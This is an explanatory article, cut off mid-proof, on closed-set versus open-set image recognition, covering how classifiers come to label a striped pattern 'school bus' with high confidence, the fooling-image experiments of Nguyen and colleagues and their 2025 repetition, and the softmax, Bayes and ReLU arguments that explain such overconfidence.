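# Open-set and closed-set image recognition, and why striped patterns are labelled school buses

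## Closed-set and open-set recognition

A neural network labelled an image of alternating yellow and black bars, with no vehicle in it, "school bus" with more than 99% confidence, as Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can't Tell What's in These Simple Pictures* (2015) reported. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, describes the automated search that produced the image. The network had to choose from a fixed list of labels that did not include "none of these".

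Most image classifiers work from a fixed list of classes. People collect and label pictures of each class, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. Closed-set recognition is classification under the assumption that every image the system later receives belongs to one of the training classes. In open-set recognition, test images may belong to none of them, so the system must classify images from known classes and reject the rest. A known class is one with labelled examples in training, and an unknown class is any other class or kind of image.

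### From pixels to a label

To a network, an image is a long list of numbers. AlexNet, the network in the school bus experiment, takes in crops of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, which makes about 155,000 numbers. Successive layers of arithmetic turn these into features, properties of the image that the network computes and uses as evidence for a class. The last such layer leaves a list of feature values, $v$, and one more step turns $v$ into a raw score for each class, called a logit:

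$$z_k = w_k \cdot v + b_k$$

Training sets the weights $w_k$ and the offset $b_k$. A large positive weight means that the feature counts in favour of class $k$. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sum in the softmax denominator runs only over the classes on the list. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) still uses this sequence of features, a linear step and softmax in a system built for open-set recognition.

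Suppose a classifier has three labels, school bus, taxi and bee, and an image produces logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the bus logit to 5 raises the probability of "school bus" to 98%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many of the near-certain outputs from softmax classifiers to this fast-growing exponential.

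The largest softmax probability is called the classifier's confidence, but answers given with 90% confidence are not necessarily right 90% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it random noise. Its mean confidence was 91% on the noise and 86% on the real digits it misclassified.

### The thousand classes of ImageNet

AlexNet's 1,000 labels came from ImageNet. The full ImageNet database held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in August 2014, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. But a "model trained on ImageNet" usually means one trained on the 2012 competition set, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). That set covers only 1,000 of the categories. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test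 images, according to *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026).

Each class is a "synset", a group of synonyms for one concept in WordNet, a database of English words. Crane the bird and crane the machine are therefore separate classes, an example from *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). The organisers chose the 1,000 classes so that none is an ancestor of another in WordNet's hierarchy, so the list includes "school bus" and therefore cannot include "vehicle".

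Each photograph has exactly one correct label. Paid online workers checked the labels by looking at an image with a proposed label and saying whether the object was there. Apart from labelling mistakes, the set therefore contains no picture whose correct answer is "none of these".

### Three labels and three images

The earlier classifier, with the labels school bus, taxi and bee, now receives images of a school bus, a tractor, and yellow-and-black striped cloth that fills the frame. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

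| Image | School bus | Taxi | Bee | Closed-set answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | school bus | school bus |
| Tractor | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.03 | school bus | unknown |
| Striped cloth | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | school bus | unknown |

The closed-set system gives one correct answer. It cannot label the tractor or the cloth correctly, because its other labels, "taxi" and "bee", would be just as wrong as "school bus". Training it on more photographs of buses, taxis and bees would not give it a correct label for either image.

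In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (July 2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues distinguished classification from recognition. Classification discriminates within a given set of classes, while recognition picks out a few familiar classes from a much larger space of unfamiliar things. A recognition system therefore needs to do more than return the most likely class, because it must be able to reject inputs that belong to none of the familiar ones. Face-recognition researchers had already run open-set evaluations, but Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, credit Scheirer and colleagues with the first formal statement of the problem. That formulation penalises a system for assigning regions far from its training examples to a known class.

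Scheirer and colleagues also put a number on how open a problem is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

$N_{\text{train}}$ and $N_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of classes in training and in testing, and $N_{\text{target}}$ is the number of classes the system has to identify. If there are three training classes, all of them targets, and five test classes (the three known ones, tractors and cloth), openness is 13%. With the same three training classes and 1,000 test classes, it is 92%. Geng and colleagues noticed that the formula can give negative values, for instance with 10 training classes, 3 targets and 15 test classes, so they replace $N_{\text{target}}$ with $N_{\text{train}}$. Both versions require the number of unknown classes, which nobody knows outside a benchmark.

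Test accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, doesn't show how it handles images outside its known classes. It is the share of test images that get the correct label, and in a closed-set test every image belongs to a known class. Two classifiers could have the same test accuracy of 95% on buses, taxis and bees but respond differently to tractors. One might spread its probability evenly over the three labels, while the other outputs "school bus" at 99%. In the ImageNet challenge, answering "unknown" could lower a system's score but never raise it, because the correct answer for every test image is one of the 1,000 labels.

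Across models, accuracy and the ability to reject unknown classes seem to rise together to some extent. Bahavan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vaze and others in which ordinary classifiers, tuned for closed-set performance, matched or beat systems designed for open-set recognition. But Vaze's group had to test those classifiers on unknown classes to learn this.

### Four problems with different right answers

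A classifier can confidently give a wrong label in four different situations, and it helps to ask what the correct output would have been in each.

A network can mislabel an object even when the correct label is on its list. The copy of AlexNet in the school bus experiment gave a wrong first answer for 42.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs (its top-1 error rate). Adobe Research's *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles* describes how an unusual viewpoint can be enough to cause such an error. Since the correct label is available, more varied training images may help the network choose it. Some systems decline to answer when their confidence is low. Geng and colleagues warn against equating this kind of reject option with open-set recognition, because it still assumes a closed set and only guards against confusing one known class with another.

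Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and cats that is then shown a fox. Because the fox resembles a dog, "dog" is a natural guess if the classifier has to choose one of the two, but the correct output is "unknown".

The image may also contain no object, as with television static or the yellow and black bars. The correct output is again "unknown". Nguyen and colleagues call such a picture a fooling image when a network labels it with high confidence but people cannot recognise the labelled object in it. Static and foxes need not be equally hard to reject, because a fox shares ears, fur and a snout with the dogs in the training set, while static shares no features with them that a person could identify.

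An adversarial example is a recognisable image that has been altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, in a way that changes the classifier's label. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a photograph of a lion was relabelled "library" after such a change. In Popular Science's *Fooling the machine*, Ian Goodfellow, then a researcher at Google, describes a clear photograph of a school bus that a network labels an ostrich. This is close to the reverse of the striped image, which the network labels "school bus" although people see no bus in it. The correct label for the altered photograph is still "school bus", a known class, so a system that rejected the photograph would avoid a bad error but still not give the right answer.

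### Out-of-distribution detection

The related research field of out-of-distribution detection studies how to decide whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, without necessarily naming its class. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the images change but the classes stay the same, as with a dog in a raincoat or a pencil sketch of a bus. They count adversarial examples as covariate shift.

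Surveys disagree about how far the two fields differ. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives open-set recognition the narrower job of finding new classes within the same domain, and out-of-distribution detection the job of flagging any different data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) puts the main difference down to how researchers set up their benchmarks. Yang and colleagues take a similar view for ordinary classification, where they think both fields tackle the same problem, and they list three differences in practice:

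- An open-set benchmark usually splits one dataset by class, for example six MNIST digits as known and the other four as unknown. An out-of-distribution benchmark takes one whole dataset as known and brings in others as unknown, such as CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) against SVHN.
- Open-set recognition discourages the use of extra data in training, because its theory aims at a guaranteed bound on the risk from unknown inputs. Out-of-distribution methods often train on collected outliers.
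- Out-of-distribution detection covers more kinds of task, including images that carry several labels at once.

A strict detector of new data sources should flag the pencil sketch of a school bus, because the training data were photographs, whereas an open-set recogniser should still label it "school bus". Most out-of-distribution research avoids this conflict by concentrating on new classes, such as the tractor and the striped cloth, which both approaches should reject.

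### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

To reject anything, a system needs a threshold $\theta$ and a rejection score $S(x)$, which it computes for each image $x$. A higher score means the image is more likely to belong to a known class. Under the usual rule, as Bahavan and colleagues write it, the system outputs the known class with the highest probability if $S(x) \ge \theta$, and "unknown" otherwise. The simplest choice for $S(x)$ is the confidence. Here are ten images, again with invented scores, five from the known classes and five from elsewhere.

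| Score | Image | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | school bus | known |
| 0.97 | taxi | known |
| 0.95 | striped cloth | unknown |
| 0.93 | bee | known |
| 0.88 | second school bus | known |
| 0.72 | tractor | unknown |
| 0.61 | taxi in fog | known |
| 0.55 | fox | unknown |
| 0.43 | bicycle | unknown |
| 0.30 | television static | unknown |

With the threshold at 0.90, the system accepts three of the five known images and one unknown image, the cloth. At 0.60, it accepts all five known images, the cloth and the tractor. A threshold high enough to reject the cloth would also reject the bee, the second bus and the foggy taxi. Because raising the threshold means accepting fewer unknown images but rejecting more known ones, the best setting depends on how serious each kind of error is.

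AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random known image gets a better rejection score than a random unknown one, so an uninformative score gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. Five known and five unknown images make 25 pairs. The first bus and the first taxi each outscore all five unknowns, the bee and the second bus each outscore four, and the foggy taxi outscores three. The known image scores better in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%.

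FPR95 (false positive rate, with "known" as the positive answer) is the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known images, so lower is better. Accepting four of the five known images in this example would give only 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.61 to accept all five. That threshold also accepts two of the five unknown images, the cloth and the tractor, so FPR95 is 40%. The measure depends heavily on the lowest-scoring known images. If the foggy taxi had scored 0.75, FPR95 would have halved to 20%, while AUROC would have risen only from 84% to 88%.

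Neither number reflects naming errors. If the system accepts an image of a bee, a known class, but labels it a taxi, the image still counts as a success in both. Yang and colleagues therefore list ordinary accuracy alongside them for open-set systems. The numbers also don't depend on how common unknown images are, but the share of accepted images that are unknown does. With an FPR95 of 40%, that share is about 0.4% if 10 in 1,000 images are unknown and about 30% if 500 are.

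AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the individual confidences are absurd. The MNIST classifier that gave random noise a mean confidence of 91% still reached an AUROC of 90% against that noise, because real digits mostly scored even higher. AUROC also depends on which unknown images the tester picks. For the same classifier and score, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets and 85% against typeface characters.

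## The experiment that produced the striped school bus

An automated search produced the striped image. Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the search, write that they wanted it to draw recognisable objects and did not set out to fool a network. They posted their paper in December 2014 and published it in 2015 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference.

The experiments used an evolutionary algorithm, a procedure that makes random changes to a set of candidates, in this case images, and keeps the changes that raise a score. The score was the confidence of a fixed, already trained network. In most of the experiments, this network was the copy of AlexNet that comes with the software package Caffe. The score did not reward images for resembling photographs or making sense to people.

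### How the search worked

Nguyen's group used an algorithm called MAP-Elites (multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites), which searches for all classes at once. It keeps an archive with one place for each class, so 1,000 places for ImageNet, and each place holds the image with the highest score so far for that class. One step of the search runs as follows:

1. The program picks an image from the archive at random and copies it.
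2. It mutates the copy by changing some of the numbers that define the image.
3. AlexNet processes the copy and returns a probability for each of the 1,000 classes. The group averaged these over ten crops of the image (the centre, the four corners and mirrored versions of all five).
4. The program compares each probability with the best score so far for the same class. Wherever the copy scores higher, it takes over that place in the archive.

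With the three labels from before, the best scores so far might be 0.40 for school bus, 0.35 for taxi and 0.30 for bee, each from a different image. If a mutated copy then scores 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, it replaces the school bus and bee images, and the taxi image stays. The program may later mutate the best bee image and happen to get a better school bus, so the final image for one class can descend from images kept for quite different classes.

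The group also evolved images for one class at a time and got the same results, but MAP-Elites needed less computation. *Fooling Code*, the public software for the experiment, gives a MAP-Elites running time of about four days on 128 processor cores for 5,000 generations (rounds of mutation and selection) and 1,000 images. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, 200 generations took about five minutes on a four-core machine.

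### Why one search drew static and the other drew stripes

What a mutation does to a picture depends on how the program stores it, and Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways.

In the direct encoding, the program stores every pixel separately. Each pixel has one number each for hue, saturation and brightness, so an image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 196,608 numbers. They start as random noise. At first each number has a 10% chance of changing in a mutation, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations. Because each number changes independently of its neighbours, the pictures still look like television static after many generations. A yellow bar across the image would need thousands of separate changes that happened to produce the same colour.

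The second way uses a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, a small network that takes the position $(x, y)$ of a pixel and returns a colour. The program runs it once for every pixel. Mutations change the network's weights, its connections and the functions at its nodes, rather than individual pixels. The available functions were sine, Gaussian (a bell curve), sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) and linear. Passing $x$ through a Gaussian gives left-right symmetry, because a bell curve has equal heights at equal distances from its centre. Passing $y$ through a sine gives a pattern that repeats from top to bottom.

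Yellow and black bars need hardly any recipe at all. Fix the hue at yellow and the saturation at its maximum, and let the brightness $B$ depend only on height:

$$B(x, y) = \sigma\big(k \sin(\omega y)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The right-hand side does not contain $x$, so every row of pixels has a single colour. As $y$ increases, the sine rises and falls, and the rows alternate between bright yellow and black. A large $k$ gives the bars hard edges, and $\omega$ sets their width. A single mutation that doubles $\omega$ turns four yellow bars into eight across the whole picture. The formula is an illustration, not the evolved network itself. The search also began with CPPNs that had no intermediate nodes and added nodes gradually, so it tried simple, regular patterns first.

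CPPNs can produce recognisable pictures as well as patterns. On the website PicBreeder, people had bred CPPN pictures by picking the ones they liked, and some of the results look like real objects. AlexNet's top label for these was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. But when the search selected pictures only by AlexNet's confidence, it mostly produced ones that people could not recognise.

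### How confident the network was

The group began with digits. LeNet, a small network with an error rate of 0.94% on MNIST, gave evolved images a median confidence of 99.99% after 200 generations with either encoding, although the images look nothing like handwriting. CPPN images classified as a 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, and the group suspected that LeNet had overfitted, meaning that it had learned peculiarities of a small training set. They tested this idea on AlexNet, which had a far larger training set.

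For comparison, *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* also reports AlexNet's confidence on the real photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The figures for evolved images are medians over the 1,000 classes and five runs of the search.

| Images shown to AlexNet | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| Direct encoding, after 20,000 generations | 21.59% |
| CPPN encoding, after 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
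| All validation photographs | 60.3% |
| Photographs that AlexNet classified correctly | 86.7% |
| Photographs that AlexNet classified wrongly | 33.7% |

The search mostly failed with static. It reached 99% confidence or more for 45 of the 1,000 classes, and the paper's static images come from those. The shrinking mutations may have limited the search. If the chance of a change did halve every 1,000 generations throughout, a mutation altered about 19,700 numbers at the start and fewer than one on average after generation 15,000.

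The CPPN search did far better with a quarter as many generations. Its median confidence was 88.11%, slightly above the median for photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, so confidence alone is a poor way to filter out such images. A threshold at 88.11% would reject half of the CPPN images but also more than half of the correctly classified photographs. The comparison favours the evolved images, since each is the best result of a long search and the photographs were not selected for their scores.

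AlexNet was hardest to fool on classes 157 to 286, which are dogs and cats, where its confidence stayed low. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that ImageNet has far more classes of cats than of cars, so AlexNet saw many more pictures of these animals and may have overfitted less. The second is that the softmax splits confidence among similar classes. A pattern with general dog-like features raises the logits of many breeds together, and if 100 breeds have the same logit, none of them can get more than 1%. The first explanation implies that more training data would make fooling harder, and the second implies that more classes would.

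Besides evolution, the group used gradient ascent, which calculates how each pixel should change to raise the confidence for a chosen class, then repeatedly changes all the pixels slightly in that direction. Starting from the average ImageNet image plus a small amount of noise, this method reached 99.99% confidence with pictures that were also mostly unrecognisable but looked different from both kinds of evolved image. When the group added terms that favour smoother or fainter pictures, more recognisable parts of objects appeared and the confidence generally dropped a little.

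The search kept only the best image for each class and threw away the rest, so none of these percentages is an error rate. The search proves that confident mistakes of this kind exist for most of ImageNet's classes, and that a fairly simple program can find them. To measure how often they occur, someone would have to fix a source of images, such as a week of frames from a car's camera, and count the confident mistakes in it.

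### The bars and the static

The text of the paper never mentions a school bus. It describes a starfish image with the blue of water and the orange of the animal, a baseball with red stitching on white, and a remote control with a grid of buttons. The captions give confidences only for groups of images: at least 99.6% for the selection that opens the paper, and a mean of 99.12% for a larger display that the researchers assembled to show variety. The school bus is probably in the larger display, because the monarch butterfly and the ski mask that Slate describes alongside it are. The mean doesn't give the confidence for the school bus image alone, and the figure of more than 99% for that image comes from Slate.

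Another version of the story attaches the school bus label to the wrong image. In *Research Highlights How AI Sees*, a post on the technology news site Slashdot, anguyen8 wrote that networks label TV static a school bus with 99.99% confidence. The username matches the e-mail address of the paper's first author, but in the paper the static is labelled a lion or a motorcycle. Slate adds the labels centipede, cheetah and peacock. The Slashdot post later describes the school bus as alternating yellow and black lines with no need for a windshield or wheels. Auburn University's *Auburn researcher shows how artificial intelligence can be fooled* (2018) also describes yellow and black lines, and specifies that they are horizontal.

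The mix-up matters because a person who hears the label can guess what the network responded to in the bars, which share their colours and contrast with a real school bus, but usually can't do so with static. Nguyen's group says that people might pick out a few features of the class in some of these images after hearing the label, but that nobody would name the class without it.

### Repeated elements

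Many CPPN images repeat one element, as the remote control image does with its buttons. This could simply come from the encoding, since CPPNs tend to repeat elements whether or not repetition raises the network's confidence. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and showed AlexNet the edited images. In many cases its confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had raised the score, but the rest of the image was enough to produce most of it.

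They take this as a sign that the network relies more on small and medium-sized features than on an object's overall structure. They argue that a network that had learned how a fox is put together should become less confident when a picture contains many pairs of fox ears. The test supports this only loosely, because they edited a selection of images and do not report the average drop in confidence over a larger set.

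Related classes within one run tended to end up with similar images. One type of image scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and another for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. A second run produced a different type of image for the same lizards. AlexNet therefore accepted more than one pattern for a class, and which one the search found depended on chance. The group had thought the search might instead fill all 1,000 places with nearly identical images, because earlier work had shown that invisible changes to an image can switch its label.

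### Whether other networks make the same mistake

A commenter under the post by anguyen8 accused the researchers of tailoring their images to one fixed network. The commenter wrote that a different network trained on the same photographs would almost certainly not make the same mistake. Nguyen and colleagues tested this, and the objection is partly right.

Two networks had the same architecture and ImageNet training data and differed only in their random starting values. A set of 1,000 images was evolved against each network and then shown to the other. On average, both networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, compared with about 0.1% expected if the second network's labels were random picks from the 1,000 available. Only 6.1% of the images got the same label with at least 99% confidence from both. When the labels matched, the network the image was evolved against gave the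 higher confidence 96.6% of the time. With digit classifiers, fewer labels matched (46.0%), but more of the images (27.3%) reached 99% confidence in both.

Agreement dropped between different architectures. AlexNet gave the same first label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, a more accurate network with a top-1 error rate of 31.3%. GoogLeNet gave the same first label to 17.3% of the images evolved against AlexNet. Most images of this kind are therefore specific to the architecture that guided the search, and roughly one in five depends on something that both networks learned from the same photographs. The striped school bus might belong to either group, because these percentages cover all 1,000 classes together.

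Even when images made for one network fail to fool another, the search can find images that fool several networks combined. A further test scored each image by the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with an average of at least 90%, which means that each network gave it at least 70%. The median over all classes was 65.2%. The combination was harder to fool than AlexNet alone, for which the median was 88.11%, though that search ran for 1,000 more generations. The group also tried retraining a network with fooling images as an extra class, with mixed results.

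The group's leading hypothesis is that such images exist because a classifier assigns each class a region of possible images much larger than the area the class's training photographs occupy.

### The 2025 repetition

For a decade, the ImageNet figures came from networks dating from 2012 to 2014. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, then rebuilt both searches and ran them on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. AlexNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and ResNet-50 is the deeper of the two. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and relates every patch to every other.

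They ran each search twice, once with the 2014 settings and once for much longer. The 2014 settings average 2,000 queries (images shown to the network) per class for CPPN images and 8,000 for direct encoding. The longer runs used 50,000 for both. A third search, their own, also used 50,000. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
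| CPPN, 2014 settings | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, longer | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct, 2014 settings | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct, longer | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| Their own search | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The AlexNet results under the old settings are close to the original 88.11% and 21.59%, so the 2014 experiment replicates. In 2014, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs seemed fairly safe from static, because the search rarely found static that the network labelled with high confidence. Much of that apparent safety came from stopping the search early, since the median confidence for static on AlexNet rose from 25.89% to 99.91% with about six times as many queries per class.

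Gupta and colleagues' own search, SPOOF (simple pixel operations for out-of-distribution fooling), is simpler than either and needs no archive or recipe for patterns. It starts from an all-black image and a chosen class. At each step it picks one pixel and one of the three colour channels at random, tries a random value there, and keeps the change only if the confidence for the chosen class goes up.

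Most of the canvas stayed black. By the end, the search had changed 1.25% of the pixels for ResNet-50, 2.35% for AlexNet and 3.62% for ViT-B/16, or roughly 600 to 1,800 scattered dots in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. These changes raised confidence above 96% for at least half the classes on every network. Average confidence was lower on the two convolutional networks, at 75.42% for AlexNet and 79.53% for ResNet-50, because some classes stayed well below that level. On ViT-B/16 the average was 99.41%, so almost every class reached high confidence. The search was somewhat slower when it started from a white canvas, and slowest when it started from random pixels.

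On Nvidia H200 processors, the search took about 12 minutes for AlexNet, compared with almost 74 hours for the longer CPPN run. A CPPN's ability to draw regular patterns explains why the 2014 school bus has stripes, but a search can also find images without such patterns that a network labels with near-total confidence.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ViT-B/16 is the easiest of the three to fool in nearly all settings. This holds for the success rate, meaning the share of classes for which an attack succeeded, but not for median confidence. ViT-B/16 has the highest success rate in all five rows, with 100% in the three searches that work directly on pixels. It has the highest median confidence in only two rows, while AlexNet leads in both CPPN rows and, narrowly, in the longer run with static. Success cannot require high confidence, because AlexNet has a success rate of 65.4% in a setting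 where its median confidence is 25.89%. The clearest difference is in static under the 2014 settings, where ViT-B/16 reached a median of 95.08% and the other two stayed below 30%. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool in most settings, though SPOOF brought its median to 98.02%.

All three networks are standard public checkpoints (trained weights that anyone can download) from the software library torchvision. Gupta and colleagues describe ViT-B/16 as arguably the current state of the art, which seems too strong for a design from 2020. By 2026 there are much stronger image models, many of them trained on far more than ImageNet's photographs and not limited to its 1,000 labels. The experiment did not include any of these newer models.

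## Why a fixed-label classifier can be certain about an unfamiliar image

A classifier can give "school bus" 99% confidence for a picture without a bus for two reasons. The softmax compares only the known classes, so a class that is clearly ahead gets a high probability even if no class fits well. The classifier also assigns each class a set of images that extends far beyond its training photographs. To address both problems, Nguyen and colleagues suggested modelling how probable the image itself is. When other researchers tested this idea, models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs.

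### Softmax compares known classes only with one another

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes produces these logits for the striped image:

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 12 | 162,755 | 99.27% |
| Taxi | 5 | 148 | 0.09% |
| Bee | 4 | 55 | 0.03% |
| The other 997 together | 0 each | 997 | 0.61% |

Now subtract 10 from every logit. School bus drops to 2, taxi to −5, bee to −6 and the rest to −10, but school bus still gets 99.27%. The subtraction divides every exponential by the same number, which then cancels:

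$$\frac{e^{z_k - c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j - c}} = \frac{e^{-c}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{-c}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

If a logit measures the evidence for a class, the first set of logits indicates strong evidence for a bus and the second indicates little evidence for any class. Both sets give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

The usual training loss doesn't constrain the overall level of a network's logits, because it depends on them only through the softmax probabilities. The network could add 10 to every logit for one photograph and 50 to every logit for the next without changing its loss. Some rejection scores, such as energy, use the logits before the softmax, so they still depend on that level.

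Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, describe softmax confidence as a relative score of this kind and show that better features do not remove the problem. They used photographs of 100 types of aircraft, 50 known and 50 unknown. Of the unknown aircraft that got at least 90% confidence, a confidence threshold still accepted 48.4% as known with features from ResNet-50, and 86.9% with features from DINOv2, a stronger network that learned from images without labels. The share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly also rose, from 10.1% to 49.5%. Because these shares also depend on each system's threshold, the comparison is better evidence that the error persists with strong features than that strong features cause it.

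### The same point in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $k$ for an image $x$:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid k)\,P(k)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)\,P(j)}$$

The likelihood $p(x \mid k)$ is how probable image $x$ is among images of class $k$, and the prior $P(k)$ is how common the class is. The softmax does the same calculation if each logit is the logarithm of $p(x \mid k)P(k)$.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, bus and taxi, with equal priors, and a striped image has a likelihood of $10^{-9}$ under "bus" and $10^{-12}$ under "taxi". The image is very unlikely under both classes, but Bayes' rule still gives "bus" a probability of 99.9%. Likelihoods of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-5}$ would give the same result, because with equal priors only their ratio matters.

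The result changes once the list includes "something else", here with a prior of 1% and a likelihood of $10^{-6}$:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 49.5% | $10^{-9}$ | $4.95 \times 10^{-10}$ | 4.7% |
| Taxi | 49.5% | $10^{-12}$ | $4.95 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.005% |
| Something else | 1% | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-8}$ | 95.3% |

If the likelihoods were $10^{-2}$ for bus and $10^{-5}$ for taxi, the same third row would get almost no probability, and "bus" would stay at 99.9%. So the absolute size of the likelihoods matters once the options include an alternative outside the list.

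In practice, the figure of $10^{-6}$ is hard to estimate. Photographs of buses and taxis provide information about the first two rows, but "something else" has to cover tractors, foxes, static and every other picture, and a closed-set training collection contains none of them.

### Why yes-or-no outputs are not enough

An obvious change is to drop the softmax and give each class its own yes-or-no output, using the sigmoid:

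$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the network applies a sigmoid to each logit instead of a softmax across all of them, each class's probability depends only on its own logit. A bus logit of 12 gives 99.999%, a logit of 2 gives 88%, and a logit of −3 gives 5%. The probabilities don't have to sum to one, so the network can assign a low probability to every class.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 random noise inputs to classifiers trained on MNIST digits and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 50%. The first two rows below are for maxout networks, which are deep networks made of piecewise linear units.

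| Classifier | Errors on noise | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with yes-or-no outputs | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | 0% | none |

The yes-or-no outputs removed almost a third of the errors. Most remained because changing the output layer adds no training examples. The "school bus" output learns from photographs of buses, where the answer is yes, and from photographs of the other known classes, where the answer is no. These examples are enough to separate buses from taxis, but none of them shows that the answer for static or a striped pattern is also no. The bus logit for such an image can therefore take any value, including a high one.

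The noise in this test was rather extreme, with values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for MNIST, about two thirds of the noise values fall outside that range, so a screen could not display these inputs as they are. The errors were very uneven. The softmax network labelled 45.3% of its false digits as 5 and none as 8.

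### Decision regions are larger than the data

An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. A closed-set classifier assigns every point in that space to one of its classes. The points it assigns to "school bus" form that class's decision region, and the edges between regions are decision boundaries.

Nguyen and colleagues explain fooling images using the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image, which only requires putting the boundaries between classes in the right places. A generative model also learns what the images themselves are like. AlexNet is discriminative, so its training photographs determine roughly where the boundary between buses and taxis runs, but not how far the bus region should extend on the side away from the taxis.

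In high dimensions, the region a classifier labels "school bus" can be far larger than the part real buses occupy. Suppose real buses fill half the width of the region in every dimension. They then fill a quarter of the region in two dimensions, about a thousandth in ten, and about $10^{-30}$ in 100. AlexNet's input has far more than 100 dimensions. Actual regions are not boxes, but the example shows how a moderate margin in each direction can leave a region almost empty of training examples.

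Confidence tends to be low near a boundary and high deep inside a region. When a slight alteration changes a photograph's label, the photograph has crossed a nearby boundary and is still close to real photographs. By contrast, Nguyen's group hypothesise that the CPPN images lie deep inside a region, far from the photographs in it. They illustrate this with a drawing but do not measure the distances.

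### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a related result for networks that combine ReLUs with linear steps, such as convolutions, and with standard pooling. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. In these common networks, confidence in some class approaches 100% as the input moves outward along almost any ray from the origin.

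The proof goes in four steps:

1. If it is fixed which ReLUs are on and which are off, only multiplication and addition remain, so the logits are a linear function of the pixel values plus constants. Each on-off pattern applies within one region of the input space. There are finitely many such regions, and each is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.
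2. Multiply an image $x$ by a scale factor $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves along a straight ray away from the origin. A ray that leaves a convex region can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good.
3. In that last region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
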